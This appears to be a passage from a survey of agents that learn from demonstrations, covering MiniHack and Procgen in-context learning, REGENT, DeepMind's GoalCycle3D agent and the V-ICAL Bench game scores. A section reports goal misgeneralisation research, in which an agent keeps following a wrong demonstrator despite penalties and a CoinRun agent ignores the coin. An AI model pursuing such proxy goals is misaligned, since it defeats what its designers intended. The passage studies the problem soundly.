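Most of this training didn't require a record of the players' actions. A later frame of a video served as the goal for the earlier part, and the model learned to estimate how likely the player was to reach that frame and to predict the next frame if the player was pursuing that goal. Pantograph then taught the model to play using a smaller set of recordings that included actions.

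Pantograph reports that Pan can achieve "out-of-distribution goals", which it first sees when asked to carry them out. Alex adds that the team built test environments after training the model. A new goal can still be a picture from the agent's own world, so neither statement shows that Pan can follow a picture from a different one. Several of the goals, such as extending a cobblestone wall or adding a wooden floor to a house, would most naturally be shown as the agent's own surroundings with the work already done. Pan's training goals also came from the same video as the gameplay, so a picture from a different world would be a pairing shift for Pan, as it is for ROCKET-2.

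## Demonstrations of unfamiliar games in MiniHack and Procgen

GROOT and ROCKET-2 already know how to play Minecraft when they receive a reference. An agent shown a game it has never played must also learn from the reference what earns points and what to avoid. Raparthy, Hambro and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning*, tested whether a transformer could do this in small, simple games. They trained it on 12 games, gave it a few demonstrations of a new one and let it play without changing its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns from examples in its input.

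In most of the new games, the transformer did better with demonstrations than without. But every demonstration came from the level the agent then had to play, so it contained a solution to that level as well as information about the rules.

### New levels and new games

The experiments used two collections of games, MiniHack and Procgen. MiniHack is a toolkit for building small dungeon games with the rules of NetHack, a role-playing game from the 1980s that draws its dungeons with text symbols. Researchers can choose the layout, monsters and terrain. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) points out that this makes failures easier to interpret than in the full game. In Raparthy and colleagues' games, the agent sees a grid of 21 by 79 symbols, a status line and the latest message, and moves in eight directions. It typically earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 for bumping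 into a wall.

In Procgen's arcade-style games, the agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions, according to *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The training games included Bigfish, where the player eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. The four test games were Ninja, Climber, Jumper and Plunder. In Ninja, the player jumps between ledges to try to reach a mushroom, dodging bombs or destroying them with throwing stars. The player climbs platforms for stars in Climber, tries to find a carrot in Jumper, and fires cannonballs at pirate ships in Plunder.

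Two levels of Ninja have different ledges, but in both the goal is the mushroom and the bombs are dangerous. In a new game, the rules and rewards can change as well as the scenery. The set of possible actions stays the same within each collection, so the agent doesn't have to learn new controls.

The training and test games differ less in MiniHack than in Procgen. Six of the 12 MiniHack training games are versions of one task, walking through a series of rooms, and another is a 9-by-9 maze. Two of the test games are larger mazes. An agent might do well in those because it has learned to walk through mazes, whatever the demonstration contains.

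Raparthy and colleagues trained their transformers only on recordings of 12 games from each collection, so unlike the general-purpose models in V-ICAL Bench, the agent could not have read about the test games.

### Training on several recordings at once

Ordinary behaviour cloning trains a network on one recording at a time. Raparthy and colleagues instead joined several recordings of the same game into one long sequence:

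(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)₁, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)₂, …, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …)ₙ

Here, s is what the player saw, a is the action the player took, and the number outside the brackets identifies the recording. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence, so when it predicts an action in the second recording, it can use all of the first. At test time, the sequence starts with the demonstrations and continues with the agent's own game. Unlike GROOT's clips, these demonstrations include the player's actions, and no encoder compresses them into a goal embedding.

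An earlier recording helps the network most when it comes from the same level. To predict which way a player turns at a junction in a maze, the network can learn where the exit is from another run through the same maze, but not from a run through a different one. Raparthy and colleagues therefore controlled "trajectory burstiness", the probability p_b that a sequence contains at least two trajectories (recorded runs) from the same level. In the main experiments, p_b was 1, so every sequence did.

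Unlike in self-imitation training, the earlier run usually differs somewhat from the one the transformer has to predict, because the games are partly random. So the transformer can't always predict the next action by copying an earlier run exactly.

To test whether training on sequences of several recordings helps, the team trained two transformers on 100,000 levels of a single MiniHack game, where the player must get through six rooms. One transformer trained on these sequences and the other on single recordings. Both then received one demonstration of Labyrinth, a maze game that neither had trained on. The transformer trained on sequences achieved an average return, or total reward, of 0.780, while the one trained on single recordings achieved −0.323. If the lower-scoring transformer never found the exit, its score is equivalent to about 32 collisions with walls in each run.

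Both agents had the demonstration, but only one had been trained to use one run to predict another, so the result shows the value of that training. Measuring how much a demonstration helps requires comparing the same agent with and without it. Raparthy and colleagues did this for p_b values of 0, 0.6 and 1 and found that a demonstration generally helped more when p_b was higher.

### Copying when actions sometimes repeat

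In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so a program can finish a level by copying a successful demonstration of it, without knowing the rules. Raparthy and colleagues wrote such a program, called the hashmap, as a baseline. It stores every state in the demonstration in a lookup table, along with the action the expert took there, and repeats that action whenever it encounters the same state. In a deterministic game, this makes it an oracle, meaning that it always takes the expert's action.

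The team made copying harder with sticky actions. At each step, the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the one the agent chose. The probability of this was 0.1 in an experiment that compared MiniHack with and without sticky actions, and 0.2 in the main Procgen tests.

Suppose the agent starts in the south-west corner of a large, empty room. The demonstration goes three squares east and then two squares north to the exit at (3, 2). If a state is just the player's position, the lookup table is as follows.

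| Position | Action to copy |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | East |
| (1, 0) | East |
| (2, 0) | East |
| (3, 0) | North |
| (3, 1) | North |

A repeated action does no harm on the way east, because the program would go east again anyway. At (3, 0) it chooses north, but one time in ten the game repeats the step east and the player ends up at (4, 0). That position isn't in the table, so the program has nothing to copy. An agent that had worked out where the exit was could walk there from (4, 0).

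With a single turn, the program still stays on the route 90% of the time. With ten such turns, it would do so only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), or 11% if the probability of a repeat were 0.2. Walls make copying easier because an extra step into a wall leaves the player on the route. Copying is harder in Procgen because the state is a whole image, so an enemy in a slightly different place can prevent an exact match.

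With at least one demonstration, the transformer outperformed the hashmap in all four MiniHack games in the main test. It could evidently choose sensible actions in states the demonstration didn't contain. In Procgen, it also improved with more demonstrations and beat transformers trained on single recordings, but the hashmap was competitive with it in Plunder. That remained true when the team raised the probability of a repeated action to 0.3. The tests used up to seven demonstrations in MiniHack and up to four in Procgen, where only a few runs fit into the transformer's input.

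People recorded the demonstrations for the MiniHack tests, using 20 levels of each game. The training recordings came from trained agents, which tend to explore more than necessary. This difference also introduced a mild reference shift, which the transformer handled.

Sticky actions also seemed to help in training. Raparthy and colleagues trained one transformer on recordings with sticky actions and another on recordings without them, then gave each a demonstration of Labyrinth. The 2024 conference version of their paper lists the average returns.

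| Training recordings | Test without sticky actions | Test with sticky actions |
|---|---|---|
| Without sticky actions | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| With sticky actions | 0.96 | 0.85 |

Their explanation is that, without randomness, recordings of the same level are often identical, so the network learns only to copy. With sticky actions, it has to learn from runs that are similar but not identical. The figures fit this explanation, but each is an average over only three trained models, and the models trained without sticky actions varied a good deal. Those models still did fairly well when tested with sticky actions, so they may have learned more than exact copying, or the walls of the maze may have kept them on the route.

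### Demonstrations from the level being played

An unfamiliar game is a large world shift, and the demonstrations are unfamiliar too. But there is no pairing shift, because the demonstration and the agent's own game share a level, as they did in training. GROOT's situation in SkillForge was almost the reverse, because the game was familiar but the clips came from a different biome.

In Memento-F2, one of the MiniHack test games, the player sees a cue at the start and then walks down a corridor to a fork. The cue indicates which path leads to the goal, worth 1 point, and which leads to a trap, which loses the player 1 point. If the seed fixes both the cue and the correct path, an agent with a demonstration from a matching level can copy the turn without learning what the cue means. If the demonstration came from a level with the other cue, copying the turn would lead the agent into the trap.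 It would have to notice that the cue had changed and conclude that the other path was now correct.

Raparthy and colleagues report no test in which the demonstration came from a different level than the one the agent was playing. Only some of the training sequences combined different levels. In the talk *In-Context Learning of Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, co-author Raileanu (2023) defines non-bursty sequences as different runs from different levels. Agents trained on these sequences gained less from a demonstration of the level they were playing.

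These results therefore don't show how well any of the agents would do with a demonstration from another level. The agent trained at p_b = 0 might have an advantage, because its training sequences always combined different levels. But it practised the 12 training games so much that it could store their rules in its weights. A recording of another level would then add little that helps to predict the next action, so training would do little to teach the agent to use such recordings. GROOT's training has a similar weakness when the screen alone is enough to predict what the player will do.

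Tests on the training games support this suspicion. A demonstration made little difference to the agents' scores on new levels of those games. Raparthy and colleagues conclude that the agents were relying on what they had already learned.

A run with no demonstration is a useful control, but it removes information about both the rules of the game and the route through the level. A demonstration from another level of the same game would provide the rules without the route. If the agent did nearly as well with that demonstration as with one from its own level, it would have learned something about the game. If it did no better than with no demonstration, it probably needed the route. ICLWorld, the benchmark for learning from demonstrations, separates replaying a demonstrated situation from applying the same rule in a new one.

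### Four patterns of success and failure

To see how much the agent depended on the demonstration, Raparthy and colleagues measured how often it chose the demonstrated action when it was in a state that also appeared in the demonstration. They compared this measure, which they call in-context action accuracy, with the agent's return in eight MiniHack games and found four groups.

| Games | Agreement with the demonstration | Return |
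|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth, Memento-F2 | High | High |
| MazeWalk-15, MazeWalk-45 | Low | Fairly high |
| River-Narrow, Memento-F4 | High | Low |
| Lava-Crossing, Hide-N-Seek-Big | Low | Low |

In Labyrinth and Memento-F2, the agent followed the demonstration and succeeded. In the two MazeWalk games, it got through the maze without paying much attention to the demonstrated route. Raparthy and colleagues attribute this to the training games, which included a smaller maze. Someone looking only at the return would probably have counted these two games as evidence of learning from demonstrations.

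In River-Narrow, the player pushes boulders into a river to make a path across, and in Memento-F4 only one of four paths is right. In both games, an agent can copy nearly every action correctly and still fail because of one mistake that it can't undo. An agent with a 98% chance of getting each of 30 critical moves right, for example, would finish only about 55% of the time. River-Narrow is weak evidence about unfamiliar games, however, because it also appears in the paper's list of training games, and the agent did badly in it there too.

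In Lava-Crossing and Hide-N-Seek-Big, the agent neither followed the demonstration nor succeeded. Raileanu explains that it drifts away from the demonstrated states early and can't recover, because neither the demonstration nor its training covers the situation it is in. Raileanu's suggestions include giving the agent more demonstrations, making it more cautious when it is uncertain, and letting it learn from its own attempts.

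In-context action accuracy is a good test of whether an agent is following a demonstration or relying on habit, but it requires states that occur in both the demonstration and the agent's own game. A demonstration from a different maze would have few or no states in common with that game, so testers would need another measure.

### Looking up the most similar screen

A year later, *REGENT* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2024) tested how well copying could work on the same four Procgen games. Its simplest program, Retrieve and Play, needs no training. It finds the demonstration image most like the current screen and repeats the action taken there. Unlike the hashmap, it doesn't need an exact match, so it always has an action to copy.

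In the empty-room example, a player who had slipped to (4, 0) would be closest to (3, 0), so Retrieve and Play would go north. It would go north again at (4, 1) and then pass one square east of the exit. It stays near the demonstrated route but can't correct the error.

REGENT, the team's full agent, combines this program with a transformer. The transformer receives the 19 most similar moments from the demonstrations, and the agent's policy is a weighted average:

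π = e^(−10d) × (Retrieve and Play) + (1 − e^(−10d)) × (transformer)

The distance d runs from 0, for a perfect match between the current screen and the closest demonstrated one, to 1. At d = 0 the agent only copies. Copying has a weight of 61% at d = 0.05 and 5% at d = 0.3. The table compares average scores given four demonstrations.

| New game | Raparthy and colleagues | Retrieve and Play | REGENT |
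|---|---|---|---|
| Ninja | 4.10 | 5.50 | 7.53 |
| Climber | 1.85 | 3.95 | 6.01 |
| Plunder | 2.50 | 8.30 | 12.33 |
| Jumper | 4.65 | 4.00 | 5.40 |

Retrieve and Play beat Raparthy and colleagues' transformer in every game except Jumper, even though it had learned nothing from other games. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the transformer's limited input forced Raparthy and colleagues to stop each run after 200 steps. Sridhar and colleagues think this is probably why the transformer scored close to random in a couple of games. But according to Raparthy and colleagues, Plunder is the only one of the four games that usually lasts longer than that, so the limit doesn't explain the gap in Ninja or Climber very well. The two teams also tested different numbers of levels, 100 for the transformer and 10 for the other two agents.

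REGENT outperforms Retrieve and Play, which suggests that training on other games helps beyond copying alone. But REGENT did no better than random in new games when Sridhar and colleagues removed its copying part. Its success seems to depend on having a demonstrated screen to copy from, and close matches are easiest to find in recordings of the same level. In training, the team retrieved moments only from recordings of the same level, and they report no test with demonstrations from a different level.

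The value of demonstrations varied widely when REGENT was tested on new levels of its training games. In Bigfish, its score rose from 11.3 with two demonstrations to 22.7 with twenty. In Caveflyer, where the player flies a ship through caves, its score stayed at about 7. The training data included only 63 levels of Bigfish, the fewest of any game, so REGENT may have had more left to learn about it.

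### Demonstrations in a different layout

More recent work shows that a transformer can follow demonstrations of new tasks without a separate copying step. *Vintix II* (2026) tested one such model on 46 new tasks from ten domains, with expert demonstrations in its input. On five new robot-arm tasks, the model's return was 8.2% higher than REGENT's. This makes it less likely that in-context learning always needs an explicit lookup, though a model without one can still learn to copy.

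Robot experiments come closer to testing a demonstration from another level. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (2026) trained a robot on 2,000 computer-generated drawing tasks, with five demonstrations of each and the drawing board at a random angle every time. It then tested the robot on 50 new drawings made by a person, with the board at a different angle than in the demonstration. The robot has to adapt the demonstrated movements to the new board angle, because repeating them exactly would produce the drawing at the wrong angle. But this is a smaller change than a new maze, because the shape of the path stays the same and only its direction changes.

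*Any2Act* (2026), another robotics paper, notes that a single demonstration can specify a task but can't supply a skill missing from pretraining, such as handling soft objects. In such cases, the researchers fine-tuned every model on a small set of examples from the new setting before testing it with a demonstration. SCRIPT2PLAY had the same limitation with written instructions.

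## Following a live demonstrator in new worlds

Raparthy and colleagues gave their agent a recording of the level it had to play. A team at DeepMind instead put a live demonstrator in the level with the agent. The agent watched and followed the demonstrator, and had to continue alone once the demonstrator left. It did this well in worlds it had never seen, but it followed a demonstrator just as closely when the demonstrator was wrong.

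The team first described the work in a 2022 preprint, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, and then in a Nature Communications paper, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023). Cultural transmission here means passing knowledge from one individual to another.

### GoalCycle3D

The team's environment, GoalCycle3D, is a square 3D world containing a few coloured spheres. Players score by repeatedly entering the spheres in a particular order, which the agent isn't told. They gain 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and lose 1 point for entering a wrong one. The first sphere they enter always earns a point, and after a mistake they continue as if the wrong sphere had been the first.

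The reverse order also counts as correct. With n spheres, the chance of picking a correct order at random is 2/(n − 1)!, which is 1 in 3 for four spheres, 1 in 12 for five and 1 in 60 for six. An agent could find the order by trial and error, but it would lose points along the way. The demonstrator is a scripted bot that has the correct order from the start.

The software generates each world at random. Worlds differ in size, in how bumpy the ground is, and in how many obstacles the player has to walk round, jump over or crouch under. The positions, colours and order of the spheres also change.

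The agent senses its surroundings with simulated lidar, a grid of 14 by 14 rays that detect what kind of object they hit and how far away it is. It therefore sees the demonstrator from the outside and has to translate what it sees into its own movements. GROOT's clips, by contrast, show the game from the player's point of view. The agent also receives its most recent reward as an input, so it can tell when it has entered a wrong sphere.

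Since the demonstrator and the agent share a world, a new world is a world shift without a pairing shift.

### What the agent needed in training

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, without any recordings of people. It is rewarded only for its own visits to spheres, not for following the bot. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that the agent needed five ingredients, and they trained versions that each lacked one of them.

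The agent needs an expert bot present during training. An agent that trained alone lost so many points by guessing that it learned to avoid the spheres altogether. The agent also needs memory to connect what it sees now with what the bot did earlier. A version with an equally large network but no memory scored zero.

The attention loss is an extra training term, similar in purpose to the ones that trained ROCKET-2 to locate its target. The network predicts the bot's position relative to the agent, and the loss is the error in that prediction. The bot's true position is needed only during training. Without this term, the network ignored the bot and again scored zero.

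Expert dropout makes the bot disappear and reappear at random during an episode. The agent then has to remember the order to keep scoring, whereas it could score well by staying close behind a bot that was always there. An agent trained without dropout learned faster at first but couldn't continue alone. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026) reports a similar result in simulations. After the expert left, one type of learner that had copied its choices did worse than the same type trained alone. Learners that had used the expert to learn how valuable the options were kept up their performance.

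The team saw that it needed the fifth ingredient, automatic domain randomisation, when it trained an agent only in small, empty worlds with four spheres. The agent learned first to move around, then to follow the bot, and then to remember the order. Eventually it no longer needed the bot. It tried different orders and kept to the one that earned points. It also became more efficient than the bot, which always went through the middle of a sphere even though touching the edge was enough.

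That is arguably the best way to play, but the team wanted to study learning from others. Automatic domain randomisation starts with easy worlds and gradually widens the range of sizes, obstacles and other settings. It widens a range when the agent's score for cultural transmission rises above 0.85 and narrows it when the score falls below 0.75. This keeps the worlds too hard for the agent to solve alone, but easy enough for it to learn from the bot. An agent that began with the hardest worlds barely learned, and one that trained on a random mix of difficulties from the start reached only about half the transmission score.

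### Measuring cultural transmission

The transmission score compares how the agent does with and without the demonstrator:

CT = ½ (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ (A_half − A_solo)/E

E is the demonstrator's score. The agent's score is A_full when the demonstrator stays for the whole episode, A_half when it leaves halfway through, and A_solo when it never appears.

Suppose the demonstrator scores 20. An agent that can only follow scores about 20, 10 and 0 in the three conditions, which gives a CT of 0.75. An agent that also remembers the order scores 20, 20 and 0, for a CT of 1. An agent that works out the order by itself scores 20 in all three, so its CT is 0. CT therefore measures how much an agent gains from the demonstrator, not how well it plays. Values between 0 and 1 are ambiguous, as acknowledged in the preprint. For example, an agent that follows and remembers imperfectly, scoring 15, 15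 and 0, has the same CT of 0.75 as the agent that can only follow.

The team tested the agent on tasks held out from training, using replays of a human player as the demonstrator. In empty worlds with four spheres, CT reached 0.85, although the agent had trained only with five spheres and scripted bots. CT was lower with five spheres. All the human demonstrations came from one member of the team, so the agent might do worse with people who move differently.

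To test recall, the team let the agent watch a demonstrator for 900 steps and then act alone for nine more periods of the same length. It kept scoring well for several of these periods, even though its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps. The agent trained without dropout failed as soon as the demonstrator left.

The strongest evidence that the agent used the demonstration comes from a method borrowed from research on imitation in animals. Both directions round the spheres earn the same points, so the team could show the agent one direction in one episode and the opposite in another. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the demonstrated direction. Only the demonstration changed, so a remembered layout or a fixed habit can't explain this result. Like a wrong-goal control, the test shows that the demonstration determines what the agent does.

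Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that this result doesn't show whether the agent learned the order of the spheres or only a path across the ground, which would be closer to mechanical imitation. They suggest testing this by moving the spheres when the demonstrator leaves. An agent that had learned only the path would walk to where the spheres used to be.

### Inside and outside the training range

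To test generalisation more broadly, the team divided the agent's score over 1,800 steps by the bot's score over the first 900, after which the bot left. An agent that only follows gets 1, and one that also remembers perfectly gets 2. Within the training range, the agent followed and remembered in most worlds, though it scored lower in larger worlds. The table shows the results beyond that range.

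| Feature | Training range | Tested outside it | Result outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the world | 20–26 m | 18–19 m and up to 31 m | Score declines gradually in larger worlds |
| Number of spheres | 5 | 4 and 6 | Remembers with 4, and with 6 if the path doesn't cross itself; with more crossings, mainly follows |
| Bot's speed | 9–13.7 | 7.2–8.6 and 13.8–16.4 | Remembers consistently |
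| Noise in the bot's movements | None | From low levels to above 50% | Remembers up to about 30%, follows up to about 50% |

When the terrain and the obstacles were both just beyond the training range, the agent could still follow the demonstrator almost perfectly but no longer remembered the order. The preprint suggests that larger worlds may need more training and a larger memory, because the bot takes longer to complete a cycle in them.

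Most of these tests went only about 20% beyond the training range. They are good evidence that the agent can handle somewhat larger or rougher worlds, but not that it could follow a demonstrator in a different game.

### The demonstrator that gets the order wrong

Bhoopchand and colleagues also show an episode in which the bot demonstrates a wrong order and then disappears, and the agent keeps repeating that order on its own. In another episode, from the preprint, the bot starts correctly and switches to a wrong order halfway through, and the agent continues to follow it.

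Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, tested this more systematically. They paired the agent with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next, in 100 randomly generated runs with five spheres and obstacles. The agent kept following the bot and lost point after point, whereas standing still or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 point. The agent received the penalties as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

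Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They contrast this with a failure of ability, which occurred when they turned the agent's view upside down and it got stuck near one edge of the map. With the anti-expert, the agent still avoided the obstacles and kept up with the bot.

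The preprint reports that one unit in the network's memory became active whenever the agent entered a sphere. A penalty weakened this response when the agent was alone, but not when the bot was present. This suggests that the bot's presence made the network less sensitive to the penalties, though the observation is based on only a few example episodes.

The problem wouldn't have shown up in the transmission score (CT) either. If the anti-expert scores −20, and the agent scores −20 whether the bot is there all the time or half the time, but 0 alone, the minus signs cancel and CT is a perfect 1.

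### Why more new worlds would not have helped

A good demonstrator always goes to the right sphere next, so an agent that aims to follow the demonstrator behaves the same way as one that aims to visit the spheres in the right order. Testing thousands more worlds wouldn't distinguish them, however large or bumpy the worlds were. Reversing the direction wouldn't either, because both directions are correct. Adding noise comes closer to distinguishing them, but a noisy demonstrator is still trying to reach the right spheres.

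Training also used only near-perfect demonstrators, so the agent never had to learn to stop following one that was lowering its score.

Shah and colleagues describe a simpler case in CoinRun, a game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When they put it elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It scored almost the same when they made the coin invisible, so it was apparently hitting the coin only by accident. Training with the coin at random positions in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere.

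The equivalent for GoalCycle3D would be to train with some unreliable demonstrators. Both teams recommend this, but neither reports trying it. Shah and colleagues warn that it is hard to anticipate everything that stays constant in training but might change later.

Automatic domain randomisation may have made the problem worse, because it kept the agent in worlds where following the bot worked better than experimenting. The agent trained in small, empty worlds had learned to test orders for itself and might have abandoned the anti-expert, but the team doesn't report testing the two together.

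### When following is the right thing to do

Whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the demonstration is for. GROOT has no score, so the clip is its only source for the goal. If the clip shows a player hunting a cow, GROOT should hunt a cow, even if wood would be more useful. By that standard, an agent should repeat the order it was shown, even if that order is wrong and another would earn more reward.

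In GoalCycle3D, the agent's goal is to earn points, and the demonstrator is only a source of information about how to earn them. Following the demonstrator therefore makes sense at first but becomes a mistake as penalties add up. Suppose 99 out of 100 demonstrators are good, a good one goes to a wrong sphere 1% of the time, and a bad one always does. After one penalty, the demonstrator is about as likely to be bad as good. After two, the chance that it is good is only about 1%, and the agent should start exploring.

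All the demonstrators in the agent's training were good, so the starting probability of a bad one is zero, and no number of penalties will raise it. The agent's trust was reasonable given its experience. It is an error only because the designers wanted the agent to pursue the points in situations they hadn't trained it for.

An agent can also give up on a demonstrator too soon. This agent learned the right order even from a bot with quite noisy movements, which it might not have done if it had stopped following the bot at the first mistake. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) makes a similar distinction in theory. A learner that fully trusts an imperfect expert can still eventually find the best option, though more slowly, while an adversarial expert can steer it towards a worse one.

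Even a demonstrator that is reliably wrong can be useful. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), a program learned from experts who stated which of two options was better. It learned to reverse the judgements of an expert who was consistently wrong, and to give little weight to one who was wrong only some of the time. Reversing doesn't work in GoalCycle3D, because a wrong order of spheres is still wrong when reversed. But the agent could use each penalty to rule out one pair of spheres as neighbours in the correct order.

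## V-ICAL Bench: general-purpose models that watch a video and then play

The GoalCycle3D agent practised following a demonstrator throughout its training. General-purpose models such as Gemini and GPT are built for many other uses and receive a video demonstration as just another part of the prompt. *V-ICAL Bench*, released in autumn 2026, tests how well such models play 37 small games after watching clips of them. The best of 19 models scored 54.4 out of 100, while people scored 83.6. Four of the models also played without the clips and kept at least 80% of their scores, so most of their success did not depend on the clips.

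### What the model receives

The games include 19 from Atari, seven from Procgen and a few control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The designers considered more than 100 candidates and kept only those in which a player who knows the rules clearly does better than one who acts at random.

For each task, the model gets one to four clips of experienced players, reduced to one frame per second. The clips for a typical task add up to 45 frames. A caption under each frame names the action that led to it, so the model, unlike GROOT's encoder, doesn't have to guess which buttons the player pressed. The prompt also includes the game's name, the possible actions, the maximum number of moves and some basic rules, which cover only what a video can't show, such as hidden scoring or actions with delayed effects.

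The model then sees an image of its own game, chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again. All the earlier images stay in the prompt. The software hides the rewards, so the model has to judge from the screen whether it is doing well.

Each game has a fixed aim, so a clip of Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, can only show how to play Seaquest. For GROOT, by contrast, the clip sets the goal.

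### New levels and new starting points

Each of the 37 games has one basic task, and the other 305 tasks are variants of these. The 342 tasks share 148 clips, so the same clip often goes with several starting points.

For 139 of the variants, the designers changed the seed or let the game run for a while before the model took over. A new seed moves the lava in a maze game and changes the traffic in a driving game. In most Atari games a new seed barely affects the opening, so the designers let those games run first instead.

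In the other 166 variants, the software first replays a short series of recorded human moves and then hands control to the model. In one Seaquest task, the replay takes the submarine underwater just as a threat approaches from the left. The designers picked moments like this because they require an immediate decision, which the normal opening of a game may not.

A new seed that changes the layout is a mild world shift if the model never saw that level in training. The human-made starts keep the game's world but change the moment at which play begins. This is closer to a pairing shift, because the clip and the situation may both be ordinary, but the clip's first move is no longer the right one. Neither label is certain, because developers rarely disclose which gameplay their models trained on. Neither case involves a deliberate reference shift, since the clips show the same game from the same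 view. The rules also stay the same.

*V-ICAL Bench* doesn't report separate scores for the two kinds of variant, and it has no matched runs that begin exactly where the clip does. The results therefore can't show whether a new layout lowers a model's score more than a new starting point does, or how much either one lowers it.

### Scores

Experts played each game to decide what counts as 100, and every game has equal weight in the overall score. For the human results, three people played each game after watching the same clips as the models.

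| Player | Overall | One screen is enough | Memory needed | Game waits for the player | Game moves on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.6 | 99.0 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 78.3 |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 54.4 | 68.9 | 52.7 | 74.3 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.5 | 67.1 | 47.3 | 77.2 | 39.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0 | 61.5 | 46.4 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 46.7 | 82.5 | 42.4 | 68.3 | 38.8 |
| Random actions | 14.0 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 8.4 | 16.1 |

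The four models in the table scored 42% lower on average in games that move on their own than in games that wait for the player, while people scored 20% lower. Each action can last several frames, so a model has to predict where everything will be by the time it can act again. The game stops while the models choose an action, so slow reactions can't explain their drop.

Memory caused a similar problem. In Flappy Bird, for instance, a single image doesn't show whether the bird is rising or falling. The models scored 33% lower in games that require earlier images than in those that don't, compared with 17% for people. GPT-5.6-sol's score fell by almost half, even though the earlier images were still in its prompt. Random play scored higher in both of the harder groups than in the easier ones, so stricter scoring probably doesn't explain the drops. But the two harder groups overlap, with Flappy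 Bird in both, so some of the models' trouble with memory may be trouble with movement.

The lowest scores can reflect technical limits. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 12.3, slightly below random play, but 247 of its 342 runs ended because the prompt had grown too long.

The 19 models tested don't include GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, which are all stronger. These three don't seem to have public V-ICAL scores yet, so 54.4 may not be the limit of what current models can do.

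### Playing without the video

V-ICAL Bench tested four models with and without the clips to see what the clips contributed. It also replaced the basic rules with detailed ones, in which experts described the objects on the screen, how the game works and good strategies. The table shows the overall scores.

| Model | Basic rules, video | Basic rules, no video | Detailed rules, video | Detailed rules, no video |
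|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.5 | 44.8 | 48.4 | 46.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.6 | 41.2 | 44.1 | 43.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Lite | 37.0 | 29.9 | 37.2 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.5 | 30.7 | 33.9 | 34.2 |

With the basic rules, the video raised the average scores of three models by 1.8 to 7.1 points and lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.6. It raised the share of tasks passed for only two models and lowered it for the other two. Qwen3.5 passed 31% of the tasks with video and 37% without, although its average score was slightly higher with video. Each model played each task only once, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

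When models had the detailed rules, adding the video changed scores by at most 1.6 points. The pattern is clearest for Seed-2.0-Lite, which scored 29.9 with the basic rules, 37.0 with the basic rules and the video, and 37.2 with the detailed rules alone. Adding the video to the detailed rules didn't raise its score further. For this model, the clips apparently helped about as much as a good written explanation. That is still useful when nobody has written one, but there is little sign that the models learned things from the clips that are hard to put into words.

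The designers also read individual runs to see when a video helped. In CartPole, the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. Models could do this without a video by using their existing knowledge of physics, while those given one sometimes misjudged which way the pole was leaning and tipped it over. Acrobot, in which the player swings up a two-part arm, is less intuitive. Models often got the physics wrong without a video, and watching one helped by showing them how the arm responds to each action.

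In two games about navigating rooms or mazes, models that had watched a video were more likely to treat a failed action as successful, even when the screen showed otherwise. The designers conclude that a demonstration helps when it fills a gap in the model's knowledge and hurts when mistakes in reading the images outweigh what it adds. They give no scores with and without video for these two games, and they report no runs with a clip of an unrelated game, which could show whether a long prompt full of images is itself distracting.

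### When the model already knows the game

Even without the video, a model may already know something about the game. The prompt names the game, and many of the games are decades old, so pretraining may well have included guides to them. The no-video score therefore reflects existing knowledge, the basic rules and whatever the model works out while playing.

With this combination, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 30.8 points higher than random play. Adding the video raised its score by another 4.7 points, about an eighth of its total lead over random play.

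A small gain from the video is hard to interpret. A model that already knows Ms. Pac-Man well will gain little from a clip of it, even if it is good at learning from clips. A model that doesn't know the game will also gain little if it fails to understand the clip. A high score without the video suggests the first case, but testing on games with unfamiliar rules would give a much clearer answer.

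The comparison also omits the top-ranked models, Seed-2.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-sol. Neither played without video, so it is unclear how much of Seed-2.1-Pro's score of 54.4 came from the demonstrations.

### Where the models went wrong

V-ICAL Bench used another AI model to review all 1,026 runs by three of the models and trace failures to one of four stages. In the game Taxi, where the player picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, the model must first learn how the game works, including that walls block the taxi (knowledge induction). It must then see where the taxi and the walls are (state grounding), choose a route (planning) and submit the move it decided on (action commitment). The reviewer looks for the most damaging mistake and assigns it to the earliest stage that went wrong. If the taxi gets stuck because the model overlooked a wall, the reviewer assigns the failure to state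 grounding, even though the route was also bad.

| Stage of the main failure | Seed-2.1-Pro | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge induction | 10.8% | 2.7% | 14.4% |
| State grounding | 27.6% | 24.1% | 44.6% |
| Planning | 21.5% | 40.9% | 24.3% |
| Action commitment | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| No serious failure | 40.1% | 30.6% | 15.9% |

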